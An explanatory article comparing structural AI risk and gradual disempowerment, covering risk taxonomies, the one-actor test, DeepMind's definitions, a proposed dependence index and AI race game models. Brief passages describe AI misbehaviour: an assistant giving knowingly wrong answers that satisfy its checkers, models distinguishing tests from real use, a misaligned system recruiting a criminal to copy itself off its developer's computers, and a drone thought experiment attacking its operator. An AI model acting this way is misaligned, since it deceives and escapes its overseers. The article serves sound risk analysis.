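# Gradual disempowerment and structural AI risk compared

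## Background: sorting AI risks by their cause

Structural risk and gradual disempowerment both describe ways that artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm even if nobody wants it to and every system works as its makers intended. A structural risk is one caused mainly by the incentives people act under, such as a company's fear of falling behind its rivals. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. The idea of structural risk dates from 2019, and that of gradual disempowerment from 2025. Both grew out of dissatisfaction with the older practice of sorting AI risks by whether somebody misused a system or the system itself went wrong.

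### Causes and remedies

Many analysts sort AI risks by cause, rather than by domain (such as cyberattacks or biological weapons) or by how many people each would hurt, because knowing the cause helps them decide where to intervene. For example, a burglar and a faulty wire can both black out a building, but a better lock stops only the burglar. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so that the risks in each group share a set of remedies.

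Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Scams are a common example. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that people also use AI to produce material for fraud and blackmail, although systematic data on how often this happens are scarce. In such cases the system does what its user asks, and the remedies focus on the user. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for suspicious activity, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted customers and protect the model against theft.

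Accident risk is harm from AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Vetting the car's buyers would not prevent such a crash. People who work on accident risk try to make systems robust, so they do not fail badly in unfamiliar conditions, and interpretable, so engineers can see why a system acts as it does.

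Misalignment is a narrower category, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not want. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant whose confident answers satisfy the people checking them, although it has learned that the answers are wrong. The 2019 definition counts this as an accident because nobody intended it. Shah and colleagues, however, separate misalignment from what they call mistakes, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Engineers deal with mistakes through ordinary safety practices, such as testing the system, keeping it away from the highest stakes and deploying it in stages. Testing is less reliable against misalignment because some models can tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note. The DeepMind plan therefore also calls for developers to treat the model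 as computer security treats an untrusted insider, by limiting its access and closely monitoring what it does.

Misidentifying the cause of a risk can waste effort and even increase the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably follows its operator's wishes will also follow a malicious operator's wishes. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, but a developer who attended only to misalignment could easily make misuse more likely.

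Most schemes now add a further group for harms that come neither from a malicious user nor from a faulty system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, sorts risks by who or what bears primary responsibility, and reserves its last group for the effects of complex interactions. The vocabulary differs from one scheme to the next:

| Scheme | Somebody intends harm | An AI system goes wrong | The cause lies in wider circumstances |
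|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | misuse | accident | structure |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse | misalignment; mistakes | structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | malicious use | malfunctions | systemic risks |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | misuse | misalignment | systemic risks |

The last column is the least uniform. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those arising from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society, and discuss job losses and threats to personal autonomy under that heading. They warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Other schemes divide risks quite differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one that sorts them by accountability into six types, from diffusion of responsibility to weaponization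 by states.

Real cases can also fall into more than one category. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues give this example and say that their areas overlap and leave gaps. Other descriptions of risk are too broad to classify. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier documents, codes 1,480 of its 1,725 entries by the entity responsible, its intent and the timing of the harm. One description it lists as too broad is "damage to political and economic institutions", which is close to the subject here. Such damage is hard to code because it may have thousands of contributors, none of whom intends it, and no clear date.

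David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, complains that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who ignored an obvious danger, while "misuse" suggests a villain. Krueger thinks the more likely culprits are somewhat selfish people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large private gain. Several readers disputed what Krueger said the words imply. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind plan, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if nobody had done wrong, and Krueger granted that this was a good point. Much of the exchange is about connotation, but the dichotomy also has a real problem. It leaves no obvious place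 for harm that people foresee and do not want, but cause anyway because of what they stand to gain or lose.

### Agency and structure

Social scientists distinguish between agency, an actor's capacity to make choices and act on them, and structure, the lasting pattern of incentives and constraints under which actors choose.

A shopkeeper who would rather spend Sundays at home has agency, because she decides her own opening hours. She also works within a structure: every other shop on the street opens on Sundays, and customers who find her door locked may not come back on Monday. If a friend talks her into closing, the other shops still open and she loses money. A law on opening hours would change what all the shopkeepers do, including those who never wanted to work that day.

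Misuse and accident are explanations based on agency. They trace harm to someone, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have made it less likely by acting differently. A structural explanation identifies why many people in the same position would have acted in much the same way. The standard comparison is climate change. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that fossil fuels cause harm even though they work as intended and no single actor deliberately misuses them.

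Sociologists have long argued over whether structure or agency explains more of human behaviour. Anthony Giddens gave priority to neither. He argued that people reproduce structures through what they do, and those structures then shape what people do next. A shopkeeper who gives in to pressure to open on Sundays, for example, adds a little to the pressure on her neighbours. A structural explanation therefore still allows that people make choices and can be blamed for them. In the discussion below the *Clarifications* post, one of its writers draws the practical lesson that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of them.

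### Existential catastrophe

Structural risks are classified by their cause, whatever their severity, and can be as modest as a less competitive market. But the concept of gradual disempowerment includes the claim that it would be an existential catastrophe.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the two best-known definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2013, includes the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Toby Ord's, from 2020, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't list extinction separately because it would also destroy that potential, so the two definitions are nearly equivalent.

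Greaves argues that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow, because other outcomes could be about as bad. For example, an oppressive regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world and keep most future people in misery. The takeover need not kill anyone, and most of the loss would fall on later generations, whose lives would be worse than they could have been.

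A loss can count as existential without being "permanent" in the strict sense of impossible to undo. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a one percent chance of ever falling. A good future is still possible, yet it would be odd to deny that a catastrophe has happened. Greaves concludes that "potential" should depend on how likely good futures are, not merely on whether they remain possible.

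A permanent loss of influence could qualify on the same grounds. People who no longer control their economy or their state cannot correct bad decisions or choose a better future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity would lose an enormous amount of its potential if it could no longer direct economic resources toward the ends it chooses, even if living standards never fell below today's.

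Whether a lasting loss of influence is existential is more contestable than the case of the dictatorship. Greaves's examples of catastrophe without extinction generally involve far fewer people or far worse lives, and a comfortable population without influence has neither. Its situation would count only if its future were much worse than the one it could have chosen, or if self-government were very valuable in itself. Greaves allows for the second possibility, since a large enough loss of some value other than welfare might qualify. But Greaves also holds that the replacement of humanity by other beings, including AI, need not be a catastrophe if enough good lives follow. The answer therefore depends partly on what happens to the world afterwards and partly on why one values human control.

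### The two ideas and the question between them

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on 11 February 2019 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They proposed a "structural perspective", which looks at how AI changes people's incentives and environment, and how these in turn shape AI. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind and co-wrote its 2025 plan.

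In January 2025, Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague posted *Gradual Disempowerment* on the preprint server arXiv with Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Duvenaud and David Krueger. Krueger had criticized the accident-or-misuse pairing two years earlier. The six argue that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work and thought, and that AI could remove that need. An eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared in July 2025 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new experiments.

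Kulveit and colleagues may have given a more exact account of the danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had pointed to six years earlier, described one kind of structural risk among several, or identified something that the older idea does not cover. Claims of novelty do not settle this, because they usually compare the scenario with something other than structural risk. Kulveit and colleagues contrast theirs with deliberate misuse and with sudden action by misaligned AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes them as a new class, but it too compares them with AI systems that rapidly seize control.

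How a risk is classified affects who is expected to work on it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that specialists in misuse look to fields such as biotechnology for lessons, while specialists in accidents look to machine-learning engineers. They argued that structural causes also call for social scientists and historians, along with norms and institutions that change many actors' behaviour together. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because, they say, each tends to need its own approach and an AI developer is poorly placed to create new norms or institutions. They still expect some of their technical work to help. Even so, classifying a problem as structural can lead a company to leave it to governments.

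How gradual disempowerment is classified also affects the choice of tools. Kulveit and colleagues call on economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, much as the 2019 article did, but they also want technical research and ways to measure how much influence people still have, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. If gradual disempowerment is a structural risk like the others, regulation and agreements between rivals are the natural place to start. If it is something else, people could still lose their influence even if rivals kept every such agreement, and the more urgent research would be into how institutions can keep serving people whose work they no longer need.

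## Structural risk: the 2019 proposal and later definitions

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective in February 2019, governments were making AI policy quickly. They had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans, the US Congress had created a commission on AI and national security, and Canada and France had launched an international panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe welcomed this attention to risk but feared that policymakers would consider too few problems and remedies, because most analysts thought about AI risk in terms of misuse and accidents.

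### The last link in the causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the fact that a harm usually has a long chain of causes. The last link is the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Analysts who look only at this link tend to recommend measures such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not object to these measures, but they point out that every earlier link is also a place to intervene.

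Technology can contribute to harm at the earlier links by changing people's incentives. In the article's example, the European railways before the First World War worked as intended, and nobody misused them. But armies planned to move troops by rail, and the schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty.

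Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The example therefore shows how a technology could cause harm in this way, but it is weaker evidence that one did.

To find such causes, they recommend asking how AI affects the structure in which people make decisions, and how that structure affects decisions about AI.

### How AI affects structure

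AI might change political, social or economic conditions so that even competent and well-meaning decision-makers feel pressed to make harmful or risky choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest checking whether a technology makes defensive actions hard to distinguish from offensive ones, creates dangerous capabilities that spread easily, or increases uncertainty and misunderstanding. They also suggest checking whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes a competition seem winner-take-all.

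Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped a rival find hidden missiles and submarines, even a defensive state might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI systems were used in the fighting. They add a similar worry about cyber operations, and say it remains to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario is.

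A common simplification treats the 2019 article as a theory of arms races and deterrence. Those subjects do take up most of its examples, but the article also names three social and economic harms, with a mechanism for each:

- AI could make markets more monopolistic if it increases returns to scale, so that big companies gain a growing advantage over small ones.
- It could displace workers if employers find it more and more attractive to spend money on machines and software instead of labour.
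- It could erode privacy by making personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

None of these harms requires a malfunction or a malicious user, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that malice can contribute to some of them, including the erosion of privacy.

The point about labour is important for the comparison with gradual disempowerment, which also begins with AI replacing people. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe make this point in only a clause of their 2019 article, and do not ask whether people who lose their economic role would also lose influence over companies and governments.

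### How structure affects AI

Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI, and they can contribute to events that first look like simple accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a self-driving car operated by Uber that killed a pedestrian in early 2018.

Commentators at first blamed the fragility of the vision systems in such cars. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

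Better sensors would not have solved this problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more engineers or more capable ones might have helped, but the people involved would still have had careers to protect and rivals to keep up with. Reducing the risk therefore also requires changing those pressures, for example through regulation and legal liability that apply to every company.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends this kind of argument to AI developers in general. "Normalization of deviance" is a sociologist's term for an organization's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety standards. The paper compares AI development with three earlier technological disasters and argues that developers may drift toward failure without negligence or malice. On this view, a company could run a safety team, test its models for dangerous abilities, follow all its published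 safety policies and still drift, because the same organizational dynamics operate inside those processes.

Uber's engineers knowingly disabled a brake, whereas people in a drifting organization may never notice that they are making a choice. The argument for drift relies on historical analogy, which can help identify a danger without showing how far any particular AI company has drifted.

### The one-actor test

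Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. An analyst studying misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. An analyst studying accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both assume that changing one agent could significantly reduce the chance of harm. An analyst taking the structural perspective assumes that in many situations "the level of risk would basically be left unchanged" if one agent were different.

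A risk is structural if changing one actor's conduct would not have reduced it much. We can call this the one-actor test.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. If one skier had stayed home, another could have disturbed the same snow the next day.

The test concerns the level of risk, not whether a particular event would have happened. One Uber engineer who insisted on keeping the brake enabled might have saved the pedestrian's life, but the risk could still be structural if other engineers under the same pressures would have made similar compromises and caused similar crashes.

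Uber's rivals might not have done the same. If Uber was unusually reckless and its rivals all kept their braking systems on, changing Uber's conduct would have removed much of the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not describe what the rivals did. Their account gives good reason to think that incentives contributed to the crash, but it does not establish that the risk was structural by their own test.

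The test's result also depends on who counts as an actor. A legislature is arguably a single actor, and it could reduce the risk from every car company at once by tightening liability law. If legislatures counted, few risks within a country would be structural. The test makes sense only if "actor" means someone subject to the pressures, not someone with the authority to change them for everyone.

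Companies are harder to classify. For an engineer at Uber, the fear of losing their job is part of the structure, but the chief executive's conduct partly causes that fear. An analyst who treats the company as the actor will find less structure than one who treats each employee as an actor.

Whether a risk counts as structural can also change over time. If AI favours large companies, any single competitor may be unable to stop a market from becoming a monopoly. But once the monopoly exists, its owner could undo much of the harm alone, for example by lowering prices. The process that created the monopoly therefore passes the test for structural risk, but the harm that follows may not.

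### The two recommendations

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's first recommendation was to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy. Many of these scholars spend their careers studying how climate change, segregation and war can come about without anyone wanting them. Apart from some economists, however, they had been slow to take an interest in AI. They would also need to work closely with technical experts to judge how a new system changes a strategic situation.

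The other recommendation was to create or adapt collective norms and institutions. Many projects at the time focused on a single company or country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this appropriate for a problem such as accidental bias in an algorithm, which one developer can fix alone. When a situation pushes everyone toward risky action, the most effective policy is often to change everyone's behaviour together. Doing so requires:

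- a sufficiently common definition of the problem;
- agreement on where to draw the lines;
- technical means of monitoring them;
- political means of credibly punishing those who cross them.

Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can provide much of this, and the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of money and expertise. Between countries, no higher authority can impose a solution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage from machine speed. Work knew that such weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but a country that gave them up alone could still face an enemy that had them.

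The article ends with the encouraging point that states have sometimes contained the destabilizing effects of a technology, at least for a while. Its examples are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted governments to start working out how to negotiate while times were relatively calm, rather than in the middle of a crisis.

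### Perspective or category?

The 2019 article presents structure as a way of looking at risk. The phrase "structural risks" appears only once, in the final paragraph. Others soon began using the phrase for a third kind of risk, alongside misuse and accidents.

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for example, lists accident, misuse and structural risks together and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. *How could AI governance go wrong?*, an introductory talk from February 2022, gives each kind its own picture: paper clips for accidents, "some very bad men" for misuse, and nuclear war for "structural or systemic risks". (The paper clips allude to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into them.)

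Sam Clarke, then an AI governance researcher, had objected to this usage a month earlier. Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which Clarke posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 January 2022. Many of its points came from a talk by Zwetsloot. The post defines structural factors as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that result in harm. An analyst can look for such incentives behind any risk, including misuse and accident risks.

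Clarke and Whittlestone therefore argue that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much priority structural risk deserves. This is like asking what share of illnesses are genetic, when genes play some part in most of them. They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

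A footnote in the post still allows someone to define structural risks as a category, made up of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided that they say so and accept vague boundaries. The post also describes two groups of risks that the structural perspective helps people notice, which correspond to the two questions in the 2019 article.

The first group is "AI risks with structural causes". It includes the Uber crash. It also includes a case involving both incentives and misuse, in which language models spread because researchers gain a reputation by publishing, and somebody then uses the models for mass misinformation. In other stories in the group, competent people with no bad intent hand over control to increasingly advanced systems because they cannot otherwise remain economically or militarily competitive. Clarke and Whittlestone place these stories outside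 both misuse and accident, and these are the examples closest to gradual disempowerment.

The other group consists of "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, where the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. Besides nuclear war and monopoly, they mention that AI could speed up dangerous areas of biotechnology, and bad actors could then use the results. AI could also make misinformation so easy to produce that people no longer know what to trust, which would make it harder for them to respond together to a crisis such as a pandemic.

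Using "structural" as a category of risk isn't necessarily a mistake. The one-actor test gives the category a rough boundary, because some risks would fall sharply if one actor changed and others would barely fall. The boundary is vague because the test does not define how large a reduction counts as "much". But the category can mislead people who treat it as separate from accidents and misuse. Someone who classifies the Uber crash as an accident may never ask about career pressure, which is the oversight Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to prevent.

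Definitions of structural risk also differ. *What we're missing*, another forum post, describes structural risks as those in which bad outcomes arise from an accumulation of events. This definition leaves out incentives, so it would cover a long series of unrelated errors, which Clarke and Whittlestone would not call structural. It might also exclude a war that began with one decision under pressure.

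Some classifications cover the same risks without using the word "structural". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one that lists an AI race and organizational risks separately, which separates the market pressure on Uber from the pressure inside the company. Another scheme it describes lists "collective disempowerment" alongside systemic and delayed harms, as if these were different things.

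In the discussion below the *Clarifications* post, one of its writers later doubted the whole exercise, because calling a risk structural if it is "mostly" due to incentives seemed unclear and rather unnecessary. That is a fair criticism of the label, but less so of the perspective, which requires only that incentives contributed to the risk.

### Krueger's objection: knowing recklessness

In a post of 30 January 2023 that argued against dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse, Krueger thought that the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change". Krueger recommended the *Clarifications* post as a good primer, even though it had argued that such claims about proportions make no sense. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Krueger can be understood as saying that structural causes are important in most of the ways that AI could cause an existential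 catastrophe.

Krueger expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore externalities, the harms that fall on other people. Krueger considered this the default for any unregulated technology with large potential externalities. Such a company knows about the danger but does not want the harm, so its conduct is neither misuse nor quite an accident.

The law has words for these intermediate cases. Krueger's post included a slide on legal notions of blame, and a comment under the *Clarifications* post lists five:

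| Legal term | The actor's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Intent | wants the harm |
| Oblique intent | knows that the harm will follow as a side effect |
| Recklessness | knows that the harm may follow |
| Negligence | should have known that it might |
| Accident | could not have been expected to know |

The same commenter roughly equates misuse with intent, so a strict division into misuse and accident has no place for the three middle rows. The commenter found it hard to believe that Uber's engineers had not realized that disabling the brake would probably make the car less safe. If they did realize it, they belong in the row for recklessness.

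Many of the 41 comments under Krueger's post dispute how people use the word "accident". John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, associated industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated. Seb Farquhar, another AI safety researcher, thought this was compatible with Krueger's view. He took Krueger to mean that much of the danger comes from events that are negligent but unintended, and so lie between accident and misuse.

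Other replies defended the distinction as useful. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, wanted a simple way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that does so because its makers wanted it to. Newcomers often assume that only the second could happen, even after Byrnes has repeatedly told them he means the first. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, warned against replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that warnings about recklessness were not about them.

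Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and that his main objection was to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy. Byrnes agreed with that objection. He imagined a war between two countries, each with a powerful AI that does what its generals ask, in which the fighting wipes out humanity. Neither AI has malfunctioned, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a bad actor.

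This example supports the case against the dichotomy better than the argument about the word "accident" does, because it would remain a problem even if everyone agreed that people can be blamed for accidents. David Johnston, another commenter, concluded that solving AI alignment seems to address accident risk but not structural risk, for which it is more important to know which actions are dangerous and to stop people from taking them.

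Yet adding a structural category still leaves recklessness without a category of its own. The legal terms describe what an actor knew or wanted, while a structural explanation describes the pressures on the actor. A company with no serious rivals might knowingly risk public safety out of greed. It would be reckless, but the risk would not be structural, because changing the company's conduct would remove most of it. Conversely, a company might act under competitive pressure without realizing that its product was dangerous. To describe the Uber crash fully, an investigator needs to establish both what the engineers knew and why they acted as they did.

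### Google DeepMind's definition

Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Scott Emmons commented on Krueger's post. Two years later they and Dafoe helped write Google DeepMind's safety plan, which turned the one-actor test into a definition. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organizations or AI systems interact, and that changing only one person's conduct, or one system's alignment or safeguards, would not have prevented.

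The definition covers possible changes to an AI system's conduct as well as to the conduct of the people around it. If correcting one misaligned model would have prevented a disaster, the disaster was not structural under this definition, even if competition had led the developer to release the model too early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still have wanted to investigate the competition.

The 2025 definition also depends on whether a change would have prevented the harm, whereas the 2019 test depends on whether it would have reduced the level of risk. In the Uber case, one engineer could have prevented the crash by keeping the brake on, so the crash was not a structural harm by the 2025 definition. By the 2019 test, the risk of such crashes could still have been structural if other people would also have turned the brake off.

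Shah and colleagues soften such conclusions by saying that their four areas overlap, leave gaps, and are not a categorization. Releasing a misaligned model under competitive pressure could therefore fall into two areas and need remedies from both.

A later passage in the plan adds the conditions that no human or AI intends the harm and that its cause extends over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract it. The second condition separates structural risks from mistakes, in which a short series of AI outputs causes harm directly, but it is sometimes hard to apply. In the railway example, planners had years to revise the timetables, but governments had only weeks to deal with the crisis of 1914. Whether people had enough time depends on whether the timetables or the crisis counts as the cause.

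The condition about intent is stricter than anything in the 2019 article, which allowed that malice could also contribute to outcomes such as the erosion of privacy. It is also hard to reconcile with one of the plan's own examples, a dictatorship that uses AI surveillance to make its rule more stable, because a dictator presumably intends that result.

Several of the other examples concern individuals. AI companions might distract people from more genuine relationships, and people might lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. Shah and colleagues attribute structural risks partly to "individual human proclivities", along with complex interactions and the way society is organized. But a person who stops using an AI companion may avoid much of the harm without anyone else's help. Such cases meet the definition only when something makes it hard to stop alone, such as when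 all of a person's friends have also withdrawn into their own companions.

The list also includes the possibility that AI systems will take over more and more political and economic responsibilities, so that humanity gradually loses control. Shah and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues for this scenario but do not explain how it satisfies their own definition. They also say that the examples on their list may or may not count as severe harm.

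A diagram in the plan summarizes structural risks as harms "where no single agent is at fault". Shah had complained in 2023 that the word "structural" gave this impression. The definition does not justify the diagram's wording, because a person can be at fault for something that would have happened anyway. If ten companies each dump waste in a river, and waste from five is enough to poison it, no company could have saved the river by stopping alone, yet all ten deserve blame.

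### Kilian's feedback loops and proposed index

The definitions so far help an analyst decide whether a risk is structural, but not whether it is growing. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute tries to make structural risk measurable. The first version came out in June 2024 and the third in May 2025.

Kilian begins with a story that spread widely in 2023. A US Air Force colonel described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone attacked its operator, who had been stopping it from destroying targets. The Air Force explained the next day that the simulation was only a thought experiment. Kilian thinks such vivid stories of accidents and attacks distract from slower changes in trust, power and incentives.

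This broad definition covers the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a society, including chains of mutual reaction, incentives and inequalities of power. It has no equivalent of the one-actor test. Kilian says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings and that structure is perhaps clearer as a perspective. He still sorts structural risks into three categories.

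The first two categories adapt the groups in the *Clarifications* post. In one, a social condition comes before the danger from AI. For example, many software developers believe in publishing their work openly, but if they release a powerful model in full, other people can remove its safeguards with a little further training. In the other, an AI system comes first and changes society. Kilian's leading example is the recommendation algorithms of social media, which are said to have made users' views more extreme. The evidence here is uneven, since the paper relies in places on what is "widely believed" about the algorithms' influence on elections.

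Kilian adds a category for harmful feedback loops, in which each effect strengthens its cause. For example, competition between AI companies and rivalry between states can reinforce each other. A loop could also form in intelligence agencies, which collect far more data than their analysts can read. An agency might use AI to select what deserves attention. The analysts' reports would reflect the system's selections, and later selections would draw on those reports. The agency could come to ask a narrower range of questions, until it was unclear whether the government or the AI system was setting its priorities.

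Nobody in this example plans to take power from the government, and each step saves time. The example resembles gradual disempowerment more closely than the nuclear one does, because people are harmed by losing control over a decision, not by a war or a crash. More generally, Kilian expects businesses and governments to give up control in small steps as they use AI for work that people used to do.

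Kilian concedes that sorting risks by what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. Kilian lists the gradual surrender of decisions under social causes, because incentives drive it, but describes it as getting worse through a feedback loop. The categories are more useful as reminders of where to look for risks than as a way to separate them.

To track such changes, Kilian proposes an index similar to those that governments and investors use for political risk. It would have four parts:

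- **Diffusion:** how quickly AI improves and how widely it spreads.
- **Integration:** how far companies and armed forces have adopted it.
- **Policy:** whether governments and companies are strengthening or weakening their safeguards.
- **Dependence:** how much individuals and organizations rely on AI.

An analyst would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 100, using expert judgement where no good statistics exist. The last part includes how much businesses still need human labour. High automation and falling demand for workers together would suggest that society was becoming dependent on AI. Kilian thinks such trends could indicate how much control people will ultimately keep.

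Kilian acknowledges that the index would measure conditions that may lead to harm, not any specific risk. A high score would therefore be hard to interpret. Two countries might use AI equally widely, but only one might still have staff who could check the AI's advice and reject it. The total could also hide the most important change if better policies raised one part of the score while growing dependence lowered another.

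Kilian also recommends agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many actors who each follow set rules. A researcher could represent companies, states and malicious groups, run the model hundreds or thousands of times, and see what patterns emerge. The researcher could then apply the one-actor test directly by making one company more cautious, running the simulation again and comparing how often disaster occurs. The result would depend heavily on the rules given to the other companies, especially whether they respond to a cautious rival by slowing down or by taking its customers.

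## Race dynamics and strategic instability

People who call an AI risk structural usually mean one of two mechanisms. In race dynamics, rivals cut safety or delegate more to AI because each fears falling behind. In strategic instability, a military situation pushes even defensive states to strike first or escalate.

### A race between two labs

An invented example shows how a race can produce a result that every racer dislikes. Two AI labs are trying to build the same powerful system, and each can be careful or fast. The winner earns 100. If the winner was fast, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster, in which case the winner gets no prize and both labs lose 100. A fast lab beats a careful one 90 percent of the time, and labs that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

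A fast lab that wins gains 60 on average, because it has an 80 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 percent chance of losing 100. If its rival is careful, the fast lab wins 90 percent of the time, so its expected gain is 54. The careful lab has a 10 percent chance of gaining 100 and an 18 percent chance of losing 100 in a disaster caused by its rival, so its expected loss is 8.

| Expected payoff | If the other lab is careful | If the other lab is fast |
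|---|---|---|
| Being careful | 50 | −8 |
| Being fast | 54 | 20 |

Each lab does better by being fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast, and each expects 20 instead of the 50 it would have expected if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If one lab then decides to be careful, the risk of disaster falls only from 20 to 18 percent, because its fast rival will probably win. The risk is therefore structural by the one-actor test. But the test gives a different answer if both labs start out careful, because the first to speed up raises the risk from zero to 18 percent.

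The labs' choices also depend on how dangerous they think speed is. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent instead of 20. A lab with a careful rival now expects a payoff of 50 from being careful and only 36 from being fast, so neither lab has a reason to speed up first. A lab that expects its rival to be fast will still go fast, because it expects to gain 5 by going fast and lose 17 by being careful. Whenever the chance of disaster is between about 22 and 67 percent, the labs could stay careful without enforcement if each trusted the other to do the same. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore turn a race into a problem of trust, which is still hard to solve but easier than the race.

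### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

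A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own choice. They suggest that teams might reach it by ratcheting down their precautions, each cutting a little in response to the others' cuts.

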